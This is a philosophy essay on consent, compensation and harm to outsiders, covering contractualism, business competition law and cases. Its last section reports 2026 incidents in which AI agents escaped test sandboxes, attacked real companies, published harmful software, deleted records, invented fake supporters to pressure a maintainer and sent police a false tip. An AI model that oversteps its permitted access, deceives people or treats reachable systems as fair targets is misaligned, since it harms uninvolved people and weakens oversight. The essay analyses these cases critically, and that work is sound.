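Steuwer applies the decomposition test to a story, which its teller could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Pacific where only one pilot in four survived his allotted missions. The commanders could have chosen half the pilots by lot, sent them on one-way flights with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and spared the rest. This would have raised every pilot's chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, but the commanders rejected the plan. Under this test, they were right to do so, because an officer ordering a man into one of those planes would be sending him to certain death, and could not justify the order to him by citing his odds before the draw. If the pilot had volunteered for the draw, the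 officer could appeal to his actual consent, which is a different defence.

Some people who do harm in a role pass the test easily. Ambulance drivers may break traffic rules, and the philosopher Aaron James argues that this is acceptable because any of us may need to reach a hospital quickly. A driver who speeds through a junction puts unknown people at small risk and can justify this to each of them at that moment, but he has to brake if he sees a woman on the crossing.

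Judges mostly pass the ex ante test too, even though they know the name of everyone they sentence. Suppose that a country's courts convict 1,000 people a year on strong evidence and that 20 of them are innocent. The judge doesn't know whether the defendant before her is one of the 20. She imposes on him a small risk of injustice, which she can defend by the need to convict the guilty. If she learns that he is innocent, she can no longer defend jailing him by saying that the courts are good for everyone, including him.

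If the partner's lawyer doesn't know whether the woman cheated, he is in much the same position as the judge. But a lawyer who knows that a witness is telling the truth already knows whom he will harm. He would need a reason that holds at that moment, such as an innocent client who faces ten years in prison. A contractualist could accept this reason, because ten years in prison is a heavier burden than a morning of humiliation. If the client only wants to avoid a bill he owes, his burden isn't comparable to what the lawyer does to the witness.

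The decomposition test may prove too strict for markets. A man who opens a shop across the road from a rival can see whose living he will damage, and each of his customers saves only a little. If the test applies to his decision to open, it seems to forbid much ordinary competition. Ex ante contractualists could reply that we should judge such decisions by a general rule for traders, but then a defender of the medical experiments could ask for a general rule too. The contractualists would do better to argue that losing customers is not the kind of burden that gives a person a complaint.

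### Paying the people who lose

Compensation can bring the two versions into agreement. Suppose each of the 10,000 people pays 1 unit into a fund, and the fund pays 1,000 units to each of the ten losers. Everyone then ends up with 9 units, which is what each expected at the start. An ex post contractualist has no complaint left to consider, and it no longer matters whether we knew the ten names beforehand.

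Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualists may be unable to insist on such a fund. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from an airliner. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hit, or they could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The two schemes have the same expected value, so someone who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer payment after an injury, and would have to prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. Endörfer thinks it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

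Ex ante contractualists can answer that we still have a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Endörfer replies that if the duty only requires a lift to hospital, the theory remains callous, but that if it requires help worth $500,000, an ex post contractualist could permit air travel as well, and the ex ante version is no longer the more permissive one.

They can also answer that people are risk-averse and would want the insurance. Endörfer says a large enough payment in advance would persuade them to go without it, and mentions $10,000. But paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten or so who are hit would cost about $5 million. If 200 million passengers shared the bill, each would pay $500 for the advance payments or two and a half cents for the compensation. Endörfer thinks the cost would often be spread too thinly to matter to anyone, but a passenger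 could reasonably object to $500. So risk aversion answers more of his objection than he allows, though it would not answer it if people were willing to take a smaller payment.

Compensation has limits on either version. It can't restore a life. An ex post contractualist may still accept some deaths if they prevent more, as when speeding ambulances kill one person for every two they save, but not deaths that only make holidays cheaper. Endörfer also describes a man who points a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at someone's legs, pulls the trigger and pays for the damage in full. He acts wrongly however much he pays, because people can reject a principle for how it lets others treat them as well as for the burdens it places on them.

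For people harmed in court, compensation would therefore answer some complaints much better than others. The tenant who sued over her heating lost a day's pay at each hearing. If the side that asked for a postponement had to pay the other side's lost wages, an honest delay would cost her little, and her landlord would have less to gain from a dishonest one. An innocent man who spends six months in jail awaiting trial could at least recover his lost pay. Money would help much less for a witness humiliated by a lawyer who knew she was telling the truth, because humiliating her did not help the court find anything out.

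## Business rivals harmed by fair competition

The shopkeeper who lost half her customers to the cheaper shop across the road has now lost the rest. She has run her shop for twenty years and her savings are gone. Her rival sells fresher food, opens earlier and does not lie about her. Most people would feel sorry for her but would deny that he owes her anything, even an apology.

The owner of the new shop could say that his ruined rival accepted the risk when she opened a shop in a country where anyone may open another. That is plausible but doesn't explain much. Suppose the baker next door inherited his business at sixteen, when it was the only bakery in the village, and has never thought about rivals. If the new shop ruins the baker too, his complaint is no stronger than hers.

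A business rival harmed by fair competition never had a right to her customers, so there was nothing for her to consent to or waive. If she had such a right, either her customers would have to keep buying from her or other people would have to refrain from making them a better offer. In both cases the burden would fall on customers, who have promised her nothing.

### Schoolmasters, examinations and tea ships

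In 1410 two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school there. An index of medieval law reports at Boston University School of Law lists the masters as John Hamlyn and Richard Darcy, and the newcomer as Thomas More. The masters' fees had fallen from 40 pence a quarter for each child to 12, according to the usual report, though one old abridgment gives the customary fee as 20 pence.

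The masters lost. One of the judges, Hankford, said there can be *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal wrong. If my neighbour builds a mill and my customers go to him, I can't sue, but I can sue if he stops the water running to my mill. The masters' lawyer pointed out that the owner of a market could sue someone who set up a competing market nearby. Hankford answered that a market owner held the market as property, while the masters only held a post for an uncertain time. So the law sometimes gave people a right to customers.

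John Stuart Mill explained in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859) why society usually shouldn't protect people from losing to competitors. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss and disappointment. Mill didn't deny that the losers are harmed, but he thought that society recognises "no right, either legal or moral" in them to be spared this harm, because the general interest is better served if people pursue their aims without worrying about causing it. He thought society should step in only against fraud, treachery and force.

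In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor* (1892), a group of shipping companies that carried tea from China gave a rebate to merchants who used only their ships. When an outsider, Mogul, sent ships to Hankow for the tea harvest, the group sent ships there too and cut its prices until Mogul had to carry tea at a loss. It also threatened to drop any agent who worked for Mogul. The House of Lords held that none of this was unlawful. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen had said that it would be "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection" to forbid traders any act that might harm other traders.

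Mogul had no more right to cargoes of tea than the schoolmasters had to pupils. But the shipping companies wanted Mogul gone so that they could keep the trade, and the high prices, to themselves, not just to offer a better service. Modern competition law forbids many such arrangements. Because Mogul had no right to the merchants' business, it was not wronged merely by losing it, but the companies may still have wronged it by the way they took it.

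### A loss through prices and a loss through smoke

Suppose the shopkeeper sells 1,000 jars of coffee a month at £5 each, and each jar costs her £4. The same coffee costs her rival £3.50 a jar and he charges £4, so all her customers go to him. Suppose instead that he takes none of her customers, but smoke from his coffee roaster spoils £1,000 worth of her stock each month, and he saves £200 a month by not fitting a filter.

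| Monthly gain or loss | Cheaper coffee | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | −£1,000 | −£1,000 |
| Customers | +£1,000 | £0 |
| Rival | +£500 | +£200 |
| Everyone together | +£500 | −£800 |

Economists call her loss from the cheaper coffee a *pecuniary externality*, a cost that reaches someone through a change in prices. Marginal Revolution's *Pecuniary externalities* (2010) explains that such changes merely redistribute wealth, whereas rubbish dumped on a lawn is a real loss. The £1,000 she loses on coffee goes to her customers, while nobody gains the £1,000 lost in spoiled stock. The distinction is less clear when markets work badly. *Value, Externalities, and the Boundaries of the Market* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*, 2020) argues that some losses through prices also exceed the gains they bring to others.

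This explains why a legislator might ban the smoke and allow the cheap coffee, but it is an odd thing to say to the shopkeeper, who is £1,000 poorer either way. It also gives the wrong answer if the figures change. If a filter cost £1,500 a month, the smoke would leave people £500 better off overall, as the cheaper coffee does, but the rival would still owe her for the stock he spoiled. She has a complaint about the smoke because the stock was hers, just as Hankford's miller has a complaint about the water.

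Endörfer (2022), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, argues that these cases are a problem for the principle that the state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Its defenders usually want to allow free trade, yet trade routinely causes harm through prices. Endörfer concludes that they must either treat such harms like any others or stop applying the principle to many harms outside markets. People who think the state should prevent wrongs rather than harms avoid the dilemma, but they have to say which harms are wrongs.

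### Heath's adversarial ethic

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the effects of competition rather than from rights. He describes competition as a trap that society deliberately sets for sellers. All the coffee sellers in a town would earn more if they kept prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others, so they all end up with less. Morality usually helps people avoid such traps, for example through the rule against leaving newspapers on the train. But in a market, buyers benefit when sellers fall into the trap, and everyone can judge from the resulting prices how scarce things are. Heath therefore doesn't want a petrol station owner to ask, before lowering his price, how he would like it if the station across the street did the same.

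The same reasoning limits what competitors may do. In 1994 Hungarian manufacturers were grinding up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the colour of their paprika. Other firms had to copy them or lose sales, and officials eventually removed all the country's paprika from the shops. The paint attracted customers, but only because they didn't know about it, so it defeated the purpose of letting firms compete for them. Heath asks businesses to follow several rules, even where the law doesn't enforce them:

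- Don't profit from market failures, such as a buyer's ignorance or a chance to pollute without paying for it.
- Don't break regulations because the fine is smaller than the gain.
- Don't exploit loopholes.
- Don't copy a rival who plays dirty.
- Don't lobby against rules that would correct a market failure.

These rules would probably condemn the tea companies, who used their combined power over the market to keep an outsider out.

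Heath agrees with Applbaum that competitors seldom consent in a way that would justify much. He thinks that harming rivals by competing with them is wrong considered by itself, but that the benefits of competition outweigh the harm. He admits that this is "somewhat tricky" to defend, because it treats the losers partly as a means to other people's benefit. It also seems to give the losers too strong a complaint. Bell thought that someone whose right is overridden for good reasons may still be entitled to an apology or compensation, but the new shop owes the old shopkeeper neither. The claim that she had no right to her customers fits her case better, though Heath's theory better explains why the new shop may not put paint in the paprika.

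### Whether competing needs special permission

Adam Bailey (2014), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, rejects Heath's separate morality for markets and argues that ordinary morality already permits people to compete. For example, when two people apply for the same job, the one who gets it has not wronged the other. Even the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, need not rule out price cuts. A shopkeeper wants wholesalers to compete when she buys from them, so she can hardly want a general rule against competition.

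The two views could still give different advice. Suppose the rival could have opened his shop just as profitably in a village with no grocer. Ordinary kindness gives him some reason to go there and spare her, though he wouldn't wrong her if he didn't. Heath's adversarial ethic seems to leave little room for that reason, since he wants competitors not to worry about each other. Bailey's view seems more attractive here, and it also means that the rival needs no special permission to harm her, from her consent or from anything else.

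Other critics accept Heath's project but reject efficiency as its standard. Heath uses Pareto efficiency, which a market reaches when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Young (2021), in *Against Paretianism*, points out that a price cut isn't a Pareto improvement, because the rival firm loses. Heath knows this and relies on the efficiency of the whole market instead. Young objects that this standard describes a market in equilibrium and can't explain what is good about inventions that disrupt it. He tentatively proposes that firms should not use tactics that take more wealth than they create.

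On the figures above, the rival makes £500 a month by selling coffee at £4 and adds £500 to the total, so he just satisfies Young's principle. If he charged £4.50, he would make £1,000 but still add only £500, because the rest would come out of the old shopkeeper's profit. Read literally, the principle would therefore forbid the smaller price cut and allow the larger one. It needs some adjustment to distinguish fair competition from unfair.

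Endörfer and Larue (2024) raise a harsher objection in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*. They imagine a perfectly competitive market in which red apples go out of fashion and people buy blue ones instead. A woman who grows red apples has no savings and starves. In their example, the market is efficient both before and after the change, and consumers end up no better off. So efficiency can't justify her starvation, even though nobody exploited a market failure.

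Heath could answer that letting prices move is efficient, even if a particular movement brings no overall benefit. That seems to justify letting people buy blue apples, but not letting the red-apple seller starve. She had no right that anyone prefer red apples, and the man who grows blue ones hasn't wronged her by selling them, but she does have a strong claim that somebody feed her. The objection is therefore stronger against efficiency as a complete account of what people in a market owe each other than against the claim that rivals have no right to customers.

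### Losing customers to a lie

POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a rival drink with the words "pomegranate blueberry" in capitals on its label. The drink was 99.4 per cent apple and grape juice and 0.3 per cent pomegranate. Coca-Cola argued that the label complied with the food regulator's rules, but in 2014 the US Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A jury later found for Coca-Cola.

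But if a label like this did deceive people, the buyers would have an obvious complaint. The pomegranate company would seem to have one too, although it had no right to those buyers and nobody lied to it or about it.

Nicolas Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, argues that a company can be in exactly this position, wronged although nobody has violated its rights. He considers several rights that might explain the complaint and rejects each:

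- If POM had a right to its customers, it could object to Coca-Cola selling them real pomegranate juice.
- If POM had a right that its rivals obey the rules, it would have a complaint even when a rival's misleading advertisement backfired and cost POM nothing.
- If POM had a right that everyone who profits from the market play fair, every other law-abiding business would share it, including a hamburger chain that had lost nothing.

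On Cornell's own account, people may harm their competitors because competition is valuable to society. When someone causes a loss by acting against that value, whoever suffers it has a personal complaint. He compares this to public nuisance law. Someone who blocks a public road wrongs the public, but a trader who suffers a special loss because of it can sue for damages.

Arthur Ripstein thinks that all such wrongs depend on rights. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he argues that we wrong people by interfering with their sovereignty, roughly their authority over their own bodies and property. If you build a better mousetrap, I may lose my customers, but I'm still in charge of what I own. This is a simple explanation of why the shopkeeper has no complaint. Someone who shares Ripstein's view could say that a false label wrongs only the buyers, and that the law lets rivals sue because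 no buyer would go to court over a bottle of juice.

Cornell replies that American courts base the damages on the rival's losses, not the harm to buyers. That is weak evidence by itself, since legislators might choose this measure just to make suing worthwhile. His examples from outside the law are more persuasive. If someone lies to a landlord and gets the flat you wanted, your resentment isn't just concern for the landlord, even though you had no right to the flat.

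Cornell thinks that a right not to lose the flat through someone else's lie would only be another name for the wrong, because it would give you no control over anything. POM could have agreed not to sue Coca-Cola, but it couldn't have given Coca-Cola permission to mislead shoppers, so its consent would not have made the false label acceptable.

### Workers, suppliers and towns

When the old shop closes, its assistant loses her job and a farmer loses a buyer for his eggs. Neither was competing with the new shop, so it would be odd to tell them that this is how competition works. But they had no more right to the old shop's customers than its owner did, and the new shop doesn't wrong them by attracting those customers fairly.

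The assistant may have a complaint against her own employer. Heath thinks that a firm owes more to its employees than to its rivals, because a firm depends on cooperation and managers have power over their staff. He still expects managers to dismiss unproductive workers. But suppose the shopkeeper decided in March to close in June, and in April assured the assistant, who had another job offer, that her job was safe. If she turned the offer down, her employer wronged her, even if the rival competed fairly.

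People who aren't competitors can also suffer from unfair tactics. Static Control made microchips for firms that refilled Lexmark's printer cartridges. It claimed that Lexmark had misled printer owners into thinking they were legally bound to return used cartridges. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed Static Control to sue, even though it only supplied Lexmark's competitors. By the same reasoning, if the new shop was cheap because it illegally underpaid its staff, the old shop's assistant might have a moral complaint against the new shop. Cornell would limit such complaints only by asking whether the tactic caused the loss and whether courts could practically deal with them.

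When competition closes a shop, it can also harm people other than the owner. A retired man who doesn't drive may have nowhere to buy bread, and the café next door may close because fewer people come down the street. The man had no right to have the shop stay open, since the shopkeeper could have retired. But residents can reasonably consider his difficulty when they vote on planning rules, because they are then deciding what kind of competition to allow.

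Prices can also hurt people far away. Wilkinson's *Market Harms and Market Benefits* describes how demand from rich countries raised the price of quinoa, a staple food in Peru and Bolivia, from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770. Farmers with quinoa to sell presumably gained, but few local people could still afford to eat it. Wilkinson argues that such harms matter morally when they fall on the world's poor. Poor families need food, and their complaint is not answered by the fact that foreign shoppers took nothing that belonged to them or that nobody has a right to a low price.

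### A rival who promised not to compete

Consent does matter when an earlier agreement has given someone a right against competition. Suppose the shopkeeper had bought her shop from the man who is now opening one across the road, and as part of the sale he had promised not to sell food in the village for five years. Anyone else could still open a shop there, and her customers could still leave her, but he would wrong her by opening one in that time unless she released him from his promise. He would also need her consent to use her shop's name or recipes.

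Her own benefit from competition matters much less. Suppose competition elsewhere saves her £300 a year on what she buys, while the new shop costs her £12,000. She is worse off overall but still has no complaint against a fair rival. If competition saved her £15,000 a year, she would be better off overall, but the rival would still wrong her by telling her customers that her food was poisonous.

People consider the benefit to the public when they decide which rights to create. Patents let inventors stop others from selling their inventions, usually for about twenty years, because legislators think the public gains from this. If legislators deny shopkeepers similar protection because the public gains from that too, it seems fair for the public to help the shopkeepers and workers who lose. In the coffee example, the customers and the rival together gain £1,500 a month and the shopkeeper loses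 £1,000, so there is enough to pay for retraining and unemployment benefits and still leave a gain. The shopkeeper therefore has a reasonable claim on taxpayers, but not on her rival.

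## Bystanders harmed by AI agents

The shopkeeper had no right to her customers, so her rival needed no permission to win them. But people do have a right not to have strangers enter their private records or trick them into accepting harmful software. In 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' computers and tried to trick at least one volunteer. None of them had asked to deal with the agents. A *bystander* is a person harmed by a practice they have not joined. Anyone answering a bystander's complaint must show that she gave up her right or that something else made the harm permissible.

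### Tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, pays an outside firm, Irregular, to help test how well they can break into computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models got into the systems of three real organisations. The models were meant to attack invented targets on a closed network and were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. Another published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems ran, including one at a security company. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the company was real.

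Anthropic found the incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed them.

Anthropic and Irregular had agreed to the tests, but the three organisations had not. The courthouse testers in Iowa at least carried a letter from state court officials, although the county controlled the building. In July Anthropic said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Such a mistake might reduce the blame, but it couldn't make the intrusion authorised. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, and withdrew part of its explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning leaned towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also reported that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people in those records had even less to do with any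 agreement than the company that held them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its August *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that it ran 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and invented several people who pressed the project's human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

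The maintainer invited strangers to propose changes to the project and so agreed to read bad proposals along with good ones, but did not agree to be sent imaginary supporters. GitHub, the site the agent was using, confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke the site's terms, so the maintainer did not accept those actions by joining. The attempted deception failed, but the maintainer can still complain of it, since deceiving someone can wrong them without setting back their interests.

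In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), more than 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that another agent got past the controls on an Australian government site for health statistics, though nobody found any patient records among the files it reached.

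Some later cases involve people with no technical role. On 18 July a Claude model came across a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip suggesting that it had seen someone who matched the description. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had landed in spam. The police invite tips from anyone and must expect some to be wrong, but a false tip can also send detectives after an innocent man who fits the description and has done nothing to invite that risk.

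WorkOS sells login software to other businesses. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, published on 6 November, says that a security researcher's agent escaped its testing environment and took records from the company. The records included email addresses of some of those businesses' users, who may never have heard of WorkOS or the researcher. The researcher came forward and said that the data had been deleted.

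Agents also harm bystanders outside tests. Anthropic (2026) mentions one that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library, after he rejected its code. He was treated worse than the imaginary volunteer who lost a week of evenings to somebody's agent, and had no more reason to expect it.

### The best answer to a bystander

A developer who wanted to answer all these people could combine four arguments:

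1. Anyone who uses the internet knows that strangers' programs will reach them, and tacitly consents to it.
2. Everyone benefits from AI, and particularly from tests that find dangerous behaviour before a model's release.
3. The risk to each person is so small that anybody would have accepted it beforehand in return for those benefits.
4. Where people disagree about a risk, an elected legislature decides for all of them, and legislatures have let companies build and test agents.

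The arguments are stronger together. Somebody who never consented may still benefit, somebody who benefits only a little may face only a tiny risk, and somebody who rejects the bargain still has to live under the law. But the arguments have to apply to the same person, so a website owner's consent does not help justify harm to the man who matches the description.

### Consent by being online

The owner of a public website consents to people, and probably programs, reading it. That consent is limited, just as a shopkeeper who opens her door lets people walk in but does not let them take money from the till.

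Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the same name as the invented target, showed the same confusion in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that the model had recognised the company as real but had treated it as a fair target because it shared the target's name and was reachable from the exercise. But a company can be reachable without having agreed to be a target.

Unlike Simmons's board members, the organisations in these cases heard no announcement they could object to. The only general way to refuse strangers' programs is to stay offline, which most businesses can't afford to do. In any case, the people whose details are stored in a company's database don't decide whether the company is online.

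Assumption of risk is a better argument, since anyone who runs a server knows about intruders. But on Strudler's account, it must also be fair to leave the risk with the person who took it. WorkOS admits that its tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable password. Its customers may fairly complain about that, just as a tenant may complain to a landlord who never fitted a lock, but a burglar can't make the same complaint. A tester whose agent has escaped isn't a burglar, but he chose to run the risk and had the best chance of containing it, so it seems unfair to leave all of the loss with the people whom the weak security failed to protect.

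### Whether everyone benefits

The maintainer probably gains from AISI's work. If nobody tests models, people will learn what the models can do only when a criminal uses them, and free software projects would be among the obvious targets. If fair play requires people who benefit from a scheme to bear their share of its burdens, perhaps the maintainer should put up with an occasional accident.

But fair play can justify a burden only if the scheme needs it. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind, in a way meant to keep the tests realistic. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, the testing didn't need to burden outsiders.

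AISI allowed internet access to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. If some tests need live targets, organisations could volunteer, as they do when they hire penetration testers. A defender might answer that people behave differently when they have volunteered. The same argument was made for deceiving the receptionist, but she at least had an employer who owed her an explanation afterwards.

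The wider claim that everyone benefits from AI is harder to assess. Non-users may get cheaper goods or better medicines, but like the neighbour who hears the broadcasts in Nozick's example, they did not ask for these benefits. The maintainer has also contributed more than most people to shared resources, because others, including those who build agents, may use the project's code for free.

### A thousand people who don't use agents

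Suppose 10,000 people use AI agents and each gains 10 units. Another 1,000 people don't use them, and the agents cause ten losses of 1,000 units each, all among these non-users. The users gain 100,000 units and the non-users lose 10,000, a net gain of 90,000 units compared with having no agents.

Each non-user has a one in a hundred chance of losing 1,000 units, so she expects to lose 10. When the same 10,000 people shared both the gains and the risk, each expected to gain 9, so it was reasonable to say they would all have accepted the practice beforehand. But a sensible non-user would refuse, even before anyone knows which ten people will be harmed.

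| | Each user | Each non-user, on average | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | +10 | −10 | +90,000 |
| Each non-user also gets wider benefits worth 15 | +10 | +5 | +105,000 |
| Users pay full compensation for all ten losses | +9 | 0 | +90,000 |
| Users pay full compensation, but only four of the ten discover who harmed them | +9.6 | −6 | +90,000 |

A non-user would have no reason to accept the practice unless its wider benefits were worth more than 10 units to her. Those benefits must also come from the agents that create the risk. If a drug company used AI to find a new medicine, that would do little to excuse a different company's agent for emptying a database. Even benefits of 15 units justify only the risk needed to produce them. Suppose developers could prevent nine of the ten losses by keeping test agents off the open internet, without reducing the wider benefits.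 The non-user would then expect to gain 14 units instead of 5, and nobody could justify denying her the other 9 by pointing out that she still gains 5.

An ex ante contractualist such as Frick could say that this is too strict, because he compares the strongest complaints on each side and doesn't require everyone to gain. A non-user expects to lose 10 if people may use agents, and a user loses 10 if they may not, so their complaints are equally strong. If each user gained 12, the comparison would favour allowing agents, even though non-users would still gain nothing. This is the developer's best argument from the numbers, but it works only if missing a benefit counts for as much as having a stranger's program break into your records, which few people who believe in rights would accept. It also fails once an agent has singled someone out. The agent in AISI's test had researched the project's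 maintainers before it wrote to one of them, so the odds for maintainers in general would not answer that person's complaint.

Compensation does better, since it reduces an average loss of 10 to zero. But it works only if people find out that they have lost something and who caused it. In the July cases, the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself found out only by searching its own records. If six of the ten victims never learn what happened, non-users still lose 6 each on average, and users keep most of what they would have paid.

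These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. At least 9 of the 43 runs (about 21 per cent) with Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise seem to have involved unsanctioned actions, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. When Anthropic rebuilt a similar situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Agents in both exercises were told to attack something, so ordinary use is probably much safer. Still, a developer who says the risk is acceptable to everybody beforehand should be able to say roughly how big it is. AISI admits that it judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

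### What a legislature has accepted

A legislature doesn't need each citizen's agreement. If it decides after a fair debate that a risk is worth taking, even people who voted the other way normally have to accept the decision. This makes the fourth argument the developer's most promising one.

It assumes that legislatures have made such a decision. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal framework dedicated to AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026, and it is guidance, not a statute. General laws already count against the developer. In Britain and the United States, it has for decades been a crime to knowingly enter someone else's computer without authority. A tester whose agent does this by accident may lack the knowledge that the crime requires, but that doesn't mean the law permitted the entry.

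Another difficulty is that agents can harm people in other countries. An American company's agent got into an Australian government site, and Australians don't elect the US Congress. AISI is in a better position than a private company because it belongs to a government that answers to Parliament, but a person who maintains free software may live abroad and have no say in electing it.

A legislature that did consider the question could probably achieve what consent can't. It could license tests, limit where agents may go, and require testers to pay for accidents. A citizen who opposed the law would then have to put up with the remaining risk, as she already puts up with the risk of traffic.

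### Drivers and pedestrians

People who defend AI agents often compare them to cars. Cars kill people who don't drive and were hardly ever asked to accept the risk, but most of us still think driving is permissible.

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that injured people should recover damages if the injury came from a *nonreciprocal* risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose in return. Two pilots expose each other to about the same danger, so if they collide and neither was careless, neither has a claim. But a pilot exposes the people below to a danger they don't return, so if a plane crashes into a house, the owner can recover even if the pilot flew carefully.

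Careful drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but pedestrians pose little danger to drivers. Under Fletcher's principle, an injured pedestrian should recover damages, and so should the people in the WorkOS records, who had no agents searching the researcher's email. If almost everybody came to use agents, the risks among users might become as mutual as those among drivers, and then only the remaining non-users would have this complaint.

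Societies permit many one-sided risks. Lorries endanger cyclists, dams endanger the villages below them, and a farmer under a flight path gets nothing back from the passengers. Modern life would stop if all such risks were impermissible. This is a common reply to Fletcher's principle, but the principle is mainly about who should pay. Those who benefit from a one-sided risk, such as lorry operators and airlines, can be free to impose it and still owe something to the person it injures.

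The history of cars fits this reading fairly well. Governments allowed driving, but they also introduced speed limits, licences, number plates and, in Britain from 1930, compulsory insurance for injuries to others. French law has gone further since 1985 by letting an injured pedestrian claim from the driver's insurer in nearly every case, whoever was at fault. Pedestrians also gain more from traffic than they seem to, since most of them ride in cars and buses and all of them eat food delivered by lorry.

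An agent using an invented name has no identifier like a car's number plate, and its user seldom has insurance that would compensate a stranger. Fletcher would excuse some people who impose one-sided risks, including those whose ignorance was unavoidable. But Anthropic says that proper checks of internet access and live monitoring would have helped to reveal its mistake sooner, which suggests that its ignorance was avoidable. The comparison with cars therefore supports letting people use agents under conditions such as identification and insurance, which mostly aren't in place yet.

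### Who answers to the person harmed

A delivery driver who runs over a cyclist can't escape liability by saying that he was delivering his employer's parcels. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or careless injury) is liable to the person harmed even if the principal authorised the act. The rule for contracts is different. An agent who names her principal and stays within her authority is usually not a party to the contract. Unlike the cyclist, a buyer who signs a contract has chosen whom to deal with.

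The rule is a legal version of Applbaum's point about hired hands, that a client can't pass on a permission he never had. If the cyclist's claim depended on what the employer had allowed, two strangers could take away his rights by an agreement between themselves.

As Riedl and Desai note, the law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which it can't impose on software. A bystander harmed by an AI agent therefore has no claim against the agent like the cyclist's claim against the driver. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That makes it easy to blame a user who meant to harm a neighbour, but it is less helpful when the user gave the program a harmless task and it harmed the neighbour in a way the user didn't intend.

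Scholars have proposed different solutions. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares AI systems with employees and would hold the people behind them liable in a similar way to employers. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employer can avoid liability if the employee was acting for his own purposes. That defence wouldn't help much in the 2026 cases, because AISI and Anthropic both report that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task.

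Lior's analogy has a problem, because an employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee committed, and it is odd to say that software commits wrongs. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would judge the program's conduct by the standard the law sets for a reasonable person, regardless of its internal workings, and hold the people who build or use it responsible. On their view, using an agent instead of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes to others. This seems the fairer rule for the maintainer, to whom it makes no difference whether a person or a program invented the supporters.

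Either rule leaves open who pays. The researcher in the WorkOS case ran the agent himself, which makes him the obvious choice. In its exercise, AISI set the task and opened the connection, but Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models. The maintainer shouldn't have to sort this out. A court could let him claim from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves, as courts often do when several people cause one injury.

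Compensation comes after the harm, and some victims will never be able to trace the harm to its source. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law give AI agents duties of their own, without treating them as legal persons, and that developers design them to refuse orders to break important laws. This is meant to partly replace the deterrents that agents lack. A human employee might refuse to lie to a maintainer because he could be fired or sued, and a well-designed agent would have to refuse without either threat.

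### Developers' rules about outsiders

The two companies whose models appear in AISI's report publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version uses the word *non-principals* for people and programs whose instructions Claude doesn't act on. Claude is supposed to treat their instructions as information and still care about their interests. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. The constitution lists refusing to harm or deceive third parties for a principal as one of the habits of a good professional. When Claude weighs a possible harm, one factor is whether only people who consented to the risk would bear it. Claude is also supposed to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real.

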